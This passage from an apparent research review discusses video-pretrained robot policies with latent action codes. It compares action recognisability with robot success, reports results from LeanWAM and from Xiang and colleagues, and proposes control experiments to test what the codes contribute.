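| Everything | 34.42 | 71.3% | 89.3% |

Robot success was always higher for the versions with more recognisable actions, but image fidelity didn't follow the same order. This is suggestive at most, because the comparison covers only five versions of one model. Robot success also varied much more than recognition did, so how well a classifier can read the codes probably explains only part of the variation in success.

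In LeanWAM, training a video model on robot data made the robot's actions easier to read from the model's internal features. But when Li and colleagues let the video generator change while the codes were being learned, the finished robot's success rate on varied simulated tasks fell from 84.6% to 79.6%. They suggest that a generator that can adapt relies less on the codes and may lose some of its general knowledge.

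The evidence therefore supports the warning against inferring meaning from scores. A control like the one in the maze study would help separate the explanations. Xiang and colleagues partly tested this by replacing pretraining on human video with extra robot training that used the same amount of computation. Success on three real tasks was 53.3%, against 85.0% with pretraining, so the gain didn't come from more computation. Another control would keep the pretraining but assign each clip the codes of a different clip. If the robot still did almost as well, the gain would have come from the videos or the training schedule, not from what the codes meant.
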